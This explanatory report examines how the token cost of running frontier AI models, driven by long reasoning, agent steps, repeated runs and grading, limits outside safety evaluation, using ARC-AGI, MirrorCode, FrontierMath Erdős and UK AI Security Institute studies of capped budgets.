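# How high inference cost limits external evaluation and safety research on frontier AI models

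## What makes a frontier model expensive to test, and who tests it?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A small number of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models and sell access to them. Developers test their own models before release. Outsiders also test them, because they bring specialist knowledge and because a company should not be the only judge of its own product. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes an evaluation as a process in which researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyze its responses. Some evaluations measure a model's capabilities, for instance in hacking or biology. Others check for bad behavior, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned, or assess the developer's safety procedures.

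Most of these tests involve running the model, which someone has to pay for. A short exam question costs a fraction of a cent, but running a model at its strongest settings can cost thousands of dollars per task, as it did with OpenAI's o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. A sound evaluation needs many tasks.

### Tokens, and how a model comes to use so many

Inference is running a trained model to get output. Developers measure and bill it in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF form at about 125,000. The model processes input tokens (instructions, questions, documents) and generates output tokens, and both take computation. Raschka's *The State of LLM Reasoning Model Inference* points out that a response twice as long requires twice the compute.

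Test-time compute is the computation used to run a model on a task. There are three main ways to increase it, and all three tend to improve results on hard problems, at least up to a point.

One reason frontier models are expensive to test is longer reasoning. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the user pays for those steps as output, whether or not the developer displays them. Users can adjust how long the model reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max, and a ceiling of 128,000 output tokens per reply. At the September 2026 price of $50 per million output tokens, a reply of that length costs $6.40.

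Testing also costs more when a task takes more steps. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. At each step, the model reads the record of the task so far and chooses an action. The scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the record, which the model then reads again. Every step takes at least one call to the model, and *EarlyEval* (2026), a paper on cheaper agent testing, notes that a single task can run for dozens of steps.

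An agent uses most of its tokens re-reading the record of its earlier steps. If each step adds *k* tokens to the record and the agent takes *n* steps, the model reads *k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, so the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. At 2,000 tokens a step, a 50-step run ends with a record of 100,000 tokens, but the model has read 2.55 million. A 100-step run reads 10.1 million. Real agents don't follow the formula exactly, partly because many scaffolds summarize the record when it gets long. But *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of judgments about scientific ideas, found that raising an agent's message limit from 15 to 30 or 50 often made token use grow faster than the limit.

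The remaining way is parallel attempts, where the model tries the same problem many times and a scoring rule picks the best answer (researchers call this best-of-N). Twenty attempts cost about twenty times as much as one. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) calls adding steps sequential scaling and adding attempts parallel scaling. A tester can use both at maximum reasoning effort, and the cost multipliers then compound.

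### The bill as a product

The cost of an evaluation comes down to one line:

cost = tasks × repeats × configurations × tokens per run × price per token + grading

A run is one attempt by one model at one task. Testers repeat runs because a model that succeeds once may fail the next time, so a single run is weak evidence of how reliable the model is. Parallel attempts also run the same task several times, but their purpose is to help the model find an answer, and the tester scores only the answer chosen at the end. With repeats, the tester scores every run to measure how much the score varies. Evaluating a best-of-20 system with eight repeats therefore takes 160 attempts at each task.

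A configuration is a specific combination of model, scaffold and token budget (the most tokens the tester allows per run). Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) says that agent benchmarks measure this combination, rarely the model alone, and that small scaffold choices can raise costs tenfold. Testers also rarely get the configuration right on the first try. *EarlyEval* observes that a team tuning an agent evaluates it again after each change to the prompt, scaffold or model, and does the same for every baseline it wants to compare.

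Testers also have to grade the answers. Code can check a sum or whether a test passes, but for open-ended work testers often use another model as the judge, and they have to pay for its tokens too. Microsoft's *Making evaluations cost-efficient*, from October 2026, reports roughly a dozen judge calls for every batch run on the company's evaluation service. The cost of grading depends heavily on the judge. On PaperBench, where agents try to replicate machine-learning papers, Hugging Face puts it at $66 a paper with a small judge model and about $830 with a larger one.

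In a hypothetical example with round numbers, a tester has 100 tasks, lets the agent use a million tokens on each, pays an average of $5 per million tokens and spends $1 on grading each run.

| Illustrative design | Runs | Tokens per run | Model use | Grading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task once | 100 | 1 million | $500 | $100 | $600 |
| Ten times the token budget | 100 | 10 million | $5,000 | $100 | $5,100 |
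| Ten times the budget, eight repeats | 800 | 10 million | $40,000 | $800 | $40,800 |
| The same with a second scaffold | 1,600 | 10 million | $80,000 | $1,600 | $81,600 |

The bill for model use is 80 times as high in the third row as in the first, even though the tasks and the model are the same. The extra spending is reasonable, because the larger budget lets the model finish long tasks and the repeated runs show how reliable the score is.

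A run that solves its task before using its full token budget stops early and costs less than the table assumes. Testers can also measure how performance changes with spending without paying for separate runs at each budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, capped the dollar cost of each run and logged spending along the way with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. The agents had no information about their token or cost budgets, so one set of runs gave the success rate at the cap and at every smaller amount. Measuring performance across all these budgets costs about as much as measuring it at the highest one, which the tester must still be able to afford.

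### Why the price is not one number

The table's $5 per million tokens is a simplification, because developers charge separately for input, output and cached input. OpenAI's price list of November 21, 2026, *Flagship models*, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.40 per million cached input tokens. Anthropic's list of November 13 has the same input and output prices for Claude Fable 5.2, with cached input at $0.20. Prices also change quickly. In September, OpenAI's best model was GPT-6 Astra, at $10, $50 and $1, so in about two months the price of its top model fell by 20% for uncached input and output tokens and by 60% for cached input.

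Cached tokens are input that the service has already processed and stored, such as the earlier part of an agent's transcript. Storing them costs slightly more than ordinary input (1.25 times as much for five minutes, at Anthropic), but reading them back costs far less. Caching makes input much cheaper for agents, because most of what an agent reads at each step is text it also read at the previous step.

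If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens that each step adds in the same 50-step run, the run costs $21.40 without caching at GPT-6.2 Astra's November price, with $20.40 for reading and $1.00 for writing. With caching, it costs about $3, with $1.00 for storing the record, $0.98 for re-reading it and $1.00 for writing. Caching therefore lowers the average price per million tokens from $8.31 to $1.16. This assumes that the cache survives from one step to the next. If the agent waits half an hour for a program to finish, the run may be charged the full rate again.

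Published cost figures therefore depend on assumptions about caching. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* charges all input at the full rate because it was unclear how each provider's cache behaved. This is reasonable, but it can overstate the cost of long agent runs several times over.

Faster results also cost more. A million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra cost $20 in batch mode, where the customer waits for the results, $40 at the standard rate, and $120 in the fastest mode. Batch mode works well for long lists of independent questions but poorly for agents, because each step an agent takes depends on the result of the previous one. For much the same reason, Anthropic does not offer the batch discount on its managed agent service.

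Testers also cannot reliably predict the cost of a task from a model's listed price. Researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Microsoft ran models through more than 6,800 tasks, and in 32% of cases the model with the lower price cost more to use, according to Hindustan Times' *Spending on AI Is Becoming Almost Impossible for Businesses to Budget*. For example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro finished a task in 85 steps for $1, while the lower-priced Gemini 3 Flash took nearly 1,000 steps, cost $14 and failed. That example may be an anomaly, as the article acknowledges, but the same prompt, given five times to the same model, also cost a different amount each time. Because costs are so hard to predict, studies like *Beyond Success Rate* set dollar caps.

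All of these are list prices, which outsiders pay unless the developer grants a discount or free use. A developer testing its own model pays the running cost: chips, electricity, and whatever those chips would have earned from customers in the meantime. Those lost earnings can be large when computing capacity is short, but the developer does not pay its own profit margin, and it decides how much capacity testing gets. Price lists do not show the running cost, so an outsider cannot use them to work out how much the two differ. Hugging Face describes everyone else as "paying retail every time", often for runs that another group has already paid for.

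### Who tests from outside

The field is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide.

Some external evaluators are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities such as cyberattack and publishes Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations.

Among the non-profits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how well AI systems work on their own over long tasks and how much they can speed up AI research. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens. SecureBio, another non-profit, tests what models can do in biology. Apollo Research, which looks for scheming (a model covertly working against its developers' intentions), used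 to be a non-profit too. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with investors and a stated mission, and would sell safety products alongside its research.

Commercial firms have started evaluating frontier models more recently. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from the consultancy Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company. Academic groups mostly build benchmarks and publish comparisons of many models, often on university research budgets.

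### Testing, studying internals, and hiring the model

Inference cost affects some kinds of safety research on frontier models more than others. In black-box testing, the researcher sends inputs to the model and judges its outputs. This requires only the paid service that any customer can use, and the cost formula applies in full. There is no cheaper substitute, because a tester who wants to know what GPT-6.2 Astra can do has to run that model at the settings where it performs best.

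Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model arrives at its output from its parameters and its activations, the intermediate values it computes along the way. This requires white-box access. Outsiders have it for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but they need the developer's agreement for closed models because buying tokens doesn't provide it. Researchers studying an open-weight model rent or own the hardware and pay by the hour, so the list price per token has little effect on their costs.

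Researchers can also use a model to write code, run experiments or read through thousands of transcripts. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to check benchmark tasks for defects. The audits cost about $0.60 per task, averaged over samples of ten from each of six benchmarks, or roughly $200 to $400 for a 500-task benchmark. Researchers can choose the model for this kind of work, and a cheaper one may be good enough, depending on the task. But a group that can afford only the second-best model may get less research done. The same budget often has to cover more than one of these uses. METR, for example, spends the tokens it receives from developers on evaluations, research and engineering.

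## When did one task cost thousands of dollars, and how long did the price last?

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, which cost thousands of dollars per ARC-AGI puzzle at its strongest setting. Customers could not yet buy it.

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, looks for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test-taker must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), people solved the puzzles for roughly $5 per puzzle, while the best language models' scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024.

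ARC Prize tested o3 on 400 public puzzles and 100 semi-private ones, which it does not publish but has to send to a developer's servers whenever it tests a commercial model. It ran o3 at two compute settings, chosen at OpenAI's direction. The model scored 75.7% on the semi-private set with 6 attempts at each puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which used about 172 times as much compute.

The small setting used 33.5 million tokens on the 100 puzzles, and the large one used 5.7 billion. Both used about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra tokens went to more attempts rather than longer reasoning. The large setting made about 170 times as many attempts and scored 12 percentage points higher. In a thread on X, Ord (2025), a senior researcher at Oxford University, estimated that o3 wrote about 43 million words per puzzle at the large setting, roughly the length of the Encyclopaedia Britannica,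 and said his ten-year-old could solve the puzzles in about four minutes.

OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it helped.

### One token count, several prices

Published figures for the large setting run from about $3,000 to about $30,000 a task. All are estimates, because OpenAI never sold this version of o3 or set a price for it. ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens the model used by the per-token price of a different OpenAI model. The estimate changed when ARC Prize switched to another model's price.

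| Price applied | Per million tokens | Per task, 6 attempts | Per task, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate, December 2024 | about $60 | about $20 | about $3,400 |
| o1-pro price, March 2025 | about $600 | about $200 | about $34,200 |
| o3-pro price, December 2025 | $80 | about $27 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize states the price of $80 per million tokens in a note to its results. The other two prices can be calculated. One row of the results, for the small setting on the public puzzles, still lists $66,772 for 111 million tokens, which is the o1-pro price of about $600 per million. At $80 per million, the cost in that row would drop from $167 a task to about $22. The first price was a tenth of the o1-pro price, according to Ord. ARC Prize had raised its estimate for the small setting from $20 to $200 a task, and he presumed that the estimate for the large setting had gone from $3,000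 to $30,000. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* then gave the higher figure as the new estimate. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark's second version, lists $20,000 a task for the large setting, which doesn't match any of the three prices.

Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, explained the spring 2025 revision to TechCrunch, as reported in Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. He thought o1-pro's cost was closer to o3's true cost because of the amount of test-time compute used, but he called it a proxy until OpenAI announced a price.

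The $4,560 figure is the best of these because o3-pro was at least a version of o3 running with extra compute. At that price, the large setting cost $456,000 for the semi-private puzzles and $760,000 for the public ones. These figures reflect retail prices, not OpenAI's own running costs.

OpenAI set an official price for o3 in April 2025, but it applied to a different model from the one previewed in December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41% on the semi-private puzzles at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, mostly easier ones, so ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard. The released o3 was also smaller, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. OpenAI confirmed that the model had changed and that the preview's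 level of test-time compute was not available in the released version, so an outsider could not have repeated the 87.5% run even with half a million dollars to spend.

### What a $10,000 limit leaves out

ARC Prize had set a spending limit before it saw o3. In *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* (2024), it allowed entrants to use the internet and any amount of compute, as long as a run cost no more than $10,000. ARC Prize argued that without a limit, someone with a data center could solve the puzzles by brute-force search through enormous numbers of simple programs. It also offered to reimburse up to $2,500 of the cost of reproducing a new high score, an amount it kept well below the limit to give entrants a reason to make their code cheaper to run.

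The $10,000 limit kept o3's large setting off the leaderboard. Ord read it as a limit per task, but ARC Prize's testing policy sets it per run. Measured per run, the large setting exceeded the limit at every price in the table. The small setting would also have exceeded it at the o1-pro price, at about $20,000 for 100 puzzles, but that setting stayed on ARC Prize's chart.

The policy, in a copy from November 23, 2026, still caps each semi-private run at $10,000. ARC Prize also says there that it uses a single run rather than averaging several. This saves money, but it means the leaderboard cannot show how much a model's score would vary between runs.

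The cap became harder to keep with ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 version, which replaces the grid puzzles with small turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. Running Claude Opus 4.8 on the 55 semi-private games cost more than $10,000, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, and the organization said it would set a hard maximum per game from then on. In the same announcement, it changed the instructions it gives to models. It did not retest the six models it had already run under the old instructions because that would have cost an estimated $40,000, so their scores are not strictly comparable with later ones.

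GPT-6 Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 cost far more than ARC Prize's $10,000 cap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists twelve runs, one at each of six levels of reasoning effort in each of two scaffolds. Runs cost between $26,098 and $49,791 in the Standard scaffold, which is the same for every developer's models, and between $17,332 and $23,457 in the other, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed for its own model. The twelve runs cost about $358,500 in total, for one model on one benchmark with no repeats. ARC Prize published all of them, although a copy of its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* from the same month says that it shows only systems costing less than $10,000 to run. ARC Prize seems to waive the cap when a model is important enough.

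In the Standard scaffold, Astra cost less and scored higher at maximum reasoning effort ($26,098, 62.7%) than with no reasoning ($49,791, 35.2%). This is probably because a model that works out a game's rules early needs fewer moves, and each move requires another call to the model. The maximum-effort run still cost about $475 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

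### Long coding tasks and open math problems

The other expensive runs of 2026 come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. It developed MirrorCode with METR to measure how large a software project a model can complete alone. The model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code and match the original's output exactly on hundreds or thousands of tests.

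Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* says many coding benchmarks limit spending to around $1 to $10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. MirrorCode allows much more. In one run on one of the largest programs, the model worked for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, failing only one of 2,001 tests. Epoch believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for that job. A tester who had stopped at $10 would have seen a failure in both cases. Spending more did not guarantee success, and no model completely rebuilt any of the largest programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*.

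For its public leaderboard, Epoch runs 30 tasks three times each and limits each attempt to 10 billion tokens and seven days, which would rule out the 19-day run. At $1.16 per million tokens, a plausible average for a well-cached agent run on GPT-6.2 Astra, an attempt that used all its tokens would cost $11,600, and 90 such attempts would cost just over $1 million. Actual bills should be much lower because many attempts finish early or reach the time limit first, but an evaluator who sets limits like these has to budget without being able to predict the bill.

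FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released on September 1, 2026, has 68 math problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. In the official run, a model gets one attempt at each problem, and Epoch stops the attempt after $300 of spending or 72 hours of work. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, for $218 and $247, and that four other models solved none. Almost every attempt reached the $300 limit without a proof, so the run cost roughly $20,000, close to the maximum of $20,400 for 68 attempts.

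Epoch then gave Astra larger budgets and varied the agent setup, and the model solved three more problems. The successful attempts on those three cost between $363 and $1,384 each, all above the official cap, though the larger budgets may not fully explain the successes because the setup had also changed. Across all attempts, Epoch used over $220,000 of compute to solve five problems, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Hardly any of that went into the successful attempts, the cheapest of which cost $47. The rest went into failed attempts, including 172 at problems that Astra never solved.

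The cost of a successful attempt is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a search. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI said that an internal version of Astra had solved ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If OpenAI's ratio of failures to successes was similar to Epoch's, the cost per solution, including failed attempts, was many times higher.

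o3's cost was hard to determine because its prices hadn't been published when it was tested. When Epoch AI tests a model without published prices, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) recalculates the cost of every attempt once the developer publishes them, and counts a solution only if it cost at most $300 at those prices. This works only if the developer later sells the model that Epoch tested.

### How far the price fell

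By early 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, the version o3 took, at $0.52 a task, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The price had fallen from an estimated $4,560 a task for o3, by a factor of about 8,800 in little more than a year, and the score was higher. Using the other two estimates for o3, the factor would be about 6,600 or 66,000.

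Much of this fall comes from the choice of starting point. OpenAI's large setting was an extremely wasteful way to gain 12 points, since the small setting already scored 75.7% for about $27 per task. Measured from the small setting, the price fell by a factor of about 50.

Developers had also had years to prepare for ARC-AGI-1. Its public puzzles are available to anyone, and OpenAI trained the o3 preview on most of the training set. ARC Prize asks developers not to retain the semi-private puzzles but acknowledges that some may leak over time, because every test of a commercial model sends them to outside servers. A model trained on a benchmark's puzzles can solve them cheaply even if unfamiliar problems of similar difficulty still cost it more. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that model's scores as 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but the gap is only weak evidence of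 such training because the newer test is also meant to be harder.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a price index for AI services, provides a more direct measure. Zhu rated models by their scores on many benchmarks and checked the benchmarks that link older and newer models. Of the nine that could be checked, six showed a pattern consistent with contamination, meaning that test questions had entered the training data. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models. But under two of Zhu's three statistical methods, it reduced the estimated yearly fall in log price by 0.40 and 0.51, which is very large given that the estimates with all benchmarks included were at most 0.89. Contaminated benchmarks can therefore badly exaggerate how much cheaper a given level of ability has become, even if they rank models correctly.

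### Last year's performance gets cheaper, this year's does not

The broadest comparison of benchmark costs is by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*. They took the number of tokens that each model used on a benchmark and multiplied it by the lowest market price for that model at the time, for April 2024 to November 2025. Then they fitted an equation of the form

log(cost) = *a* + *b* × performance + *c* × time

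in which *c* gives the yearly change in cost for models that perform equally well. For the models with the best combinations of score and price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by about 12 on competition mathematics. The authors summarize the overall fall as 5 to 10 times a year. They attribute the largest part, about a factor of 3, to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, the estimate is also about 5, but with only 13 data points the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data are compatible with a price increase.

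Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This estimate is also fragile, because only a handful of models set a record on each benchmark. The two findings are compatible. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the price per unit of inference falls tenfold but a 1% better score takes a hundred times as much inference, so the new record costs ten times as much as the previous one.

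For an outside evaluator, the second trend matters more. Suppose a group can just afford $10,000 to run this year's best model on a benchmark. If both trends hold, matching this year's score will cost $1,000 to $2,000 next year, but running next year's best model will cost $30,000 to $180,000. On the same budget, the group could no longer test the best model. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such costs already strain small academic groups. They also caution that their data leave out newer agent benchmarks, which cost even more.

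However, over twelve months, the cost of evaluating one company's flagship model can rise while another's falls. The Decoder reports that on the same MirrorCode tasks, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5, while Claude Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Claude Opus 4.1.

### Testing is most expensive when the warning is most useful

In a May 2025 talk, Ben Cottier, a co-author of Epoch's earlier study of inference prices, argued that finding out what a new model can do is expensive because models do better when more is spent on running them. The same capability soon becomes cheap, and many more people can then use it, for good or ill. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that thorough and timely testing may cost millions of dollars a year. If nobody pays for it, society may get little warning of capabilities that are about to become widely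 available.

The millions are a rough guess, and Cottier's figure for the price fall, a factor of 9 to 900 a year, is probably too high for this purpose. Epoch has since written that the underlying analysis does not account for reasoning models and is unusually vulnerable to contamination. But the argument also holds at the slower rate, a factor of 5 to 10 a year, which would reduce the price of a $1,000 task to $10 to $40 in two years. A tester who waits until the test is affordable learns about a dangerous capability at about the same time as the people who might misuse it.

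### Does the cost of inference persist?

People disagree about whether high running costs will last. In the December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asked what a model costs per hour of human work it replaces. He started from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. If a model can do two-hour tasks half the time and running it on one costs $20, its hourly cost is $10.

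Ord read hourly costs off a METR chart showing how several models' time horizons grew with spending. At their most economical points, the models cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. Costs were far higher near the limits of what the models could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour, the same as a human software engineer, on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concluded that part of the progress in METR's time horizons came from spending that could not continue at the same rate.

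He acknowledged that the chart covered few models, that METR's costs for some OpenAI models may have been too high, and that he had not plotted hourly cost against release date, which is the comparison needed to answer his question.

In a separate essay, Ord gave a reason to expect the burden to last. Developers increasingly improve models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Ord argued that this training helps mainly by teaching models to make productive use of longer outputs. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but somebody has to pay for long outputs every time. Ord had already argued in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that the shift toward inference could have profound effects on how governments deal with AI.

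Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a February 2026 reply to Ord's cost analysis, accepts that new and harder tasks are expensive at first. But it objects that Ord included only models that were state of the art when they came out, which leaves out how quickly the same ability gets cheaper afterwards, as developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, teach models to reason more concisely and run them on better chips. On FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of hard mathematics, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of fivefold a year. Epoch puts the general trend at very roughly 5 to 10 times a year, so a $50,000 task might cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

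Epoch also cautions that models may need a minimum size to be good agents, which would slow the fall in price. It adds that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall, because small models that imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

Epoch's argument is the stronger one for a business deciding whether to use AI, because a business can usually wait a year or two for the price to fall. An evaluator who has to report on a model in the month of its release pays the $50,000, and by the time the price has dropped to $500, the developer has released a stronger model. Evaluators can therefore keep facing high costs even if Epoch is right about prices.

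Zhu's index (August 2026, revised November 2026) shows a much slower fall. The quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7, from January 2025 to July 2026. One reason for the difference is that Zhu's index covers models across the whole market, while the faster estimates follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score.

Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per completed task, which is closer to what an evaluator pays. This is weak evidence against the faster estimates, because Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model needs, from July or August 2026, and applied it to all earlier months. The main faster estimate, by Emberson and Roodman, is that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's series covers only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, and Zhu says the data cannot test it.

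Nearly all of the decline in the index came from new models that offered more ability at a similar price. The list prices of individual models, which Zhu followed from month to month, fell by only about 7% a year. A group that can't afford to test a particular model this year will probably find it almost as expensive next year, if the developer still sells it.

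## What does a small testing budget miss?

An evaluator who can't pay for long runs usually still tests the model, but caps the tokens, steps, time or dollars it can use. A model that hits the cap fails the task, and the score does not show whether it was stuck or still making progress. Most of the evidence on how much capped tests miss comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which published several studies on this in 2026.

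### When the score is still rising

A capability curve plots a model's score against the test-time compute it was allowed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed of AISI's studies, drew each curve from one set of long runs. *Beyond Success Rate* did the same with dollar costs. A run that solves its task after 8 million tokens counts as a failure at every smaller budget and as a success at 8 million tokens and above. The curve shows the average over all runs at each budget.

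A curve built this way can only rise or stay level. If it is still rising when the budget runs out, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do, and the test cannot show how much better the model would do with more tokens. If the curve has gone flat, more tokens would probably add little in the same setup, though a better scaffold might still raise the score.

In AISI's cyber tests, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

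success rate = *a* + *b* × log₂(tokens)

Each doubling of the budget therefore adds the same number of percentage points, *b*. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens and might solve 30% at 50 million. If that model follows the formula, the increase takes 4.6 doublings, each worth 5.4 points. The first doubling requires 2 million extra tokens per run. Another 5.4 points beyond 30% would need 50 million extra, and a success rate of 50% would take about 660 million tokens per run. The formula must fail at some point, because no success rate can exceed 100%, but where it holds, each gain of *b* points takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

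### What larger budgets revealed

The first of the studies, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, appeared in March 2026. AISI and Irregular, a company that also evaluates models' hacking abilities, each tested models released up to and including November 2025 on some of their own unpublished cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps. Both condensed the older parts of a run's history so that the model could keep working once the full history no longer fit into its input.

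The newer models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow, while older models gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as failures. AISI cautioned that it had enough runs to show the effect but too few to estimate the success rates precisely. It also could not say how much of the gain came from the models rather than the scaffolds.

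McFadyen and colleagues then looked beyond cybersecurity, running six models, from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 and from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks with the same scaffold. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five times without. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and on most of the benchmarks a run succeeded if any answer was correct.

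| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

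The two large gains are uncertain because both have margins of error of more than 10 points, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The two software gains are small mainly because evaluators already use large budgets on those benchmarks. AISI has elsewhere reported a gain of about 25% on the same benchmarks, but that came from raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Testers therefore miss a lot on these tasks if they stop at 1 million tokens, but little if they stop at 7 million.

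Counting a problem as solved if any of 999 answers is correct is also generous. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks. The rule makes more sense for programming, where an agent can run its code and see whether it works, than for exam questions, where a user who receives a dozen different answers doesn't know which one to believe. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the model was told whether its answer was right, and 9 points when it wasn't told.

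Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. They solved harder tasks, and solved them more consistently on all the benchmarks except HealthBench, but they did not always need fewer tokens. Testing under a fixed cap can therefore underestimate each new model's ability by more than it underestimated its predecessor's.

### Long tasks run out of tokens first

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it, across 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. Tokens grew as a power of human time, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

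AISI's rough figures for particular tasks suggest much faster growth. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so even an exponent of 1 would imply only about a 2,400-fold increase in tokens, but going from thousands to billions is about a million-fold increase. Perhaps the exponent describes human time as a power of tokens, which would bring the two estimates closer. In July AISI described the underlying paper as forthcoming, so an evaluator should not plan a budget from the exponent or the task figures alone.

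A fixed cap on the testing budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One such task is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

However, the time a task takes a human is only a loose guide to the token budget a model needs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organizations. With a cap of just 2.5 million tokens, the model solved all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt. Each task was estimated to take an expert more than eight hours.

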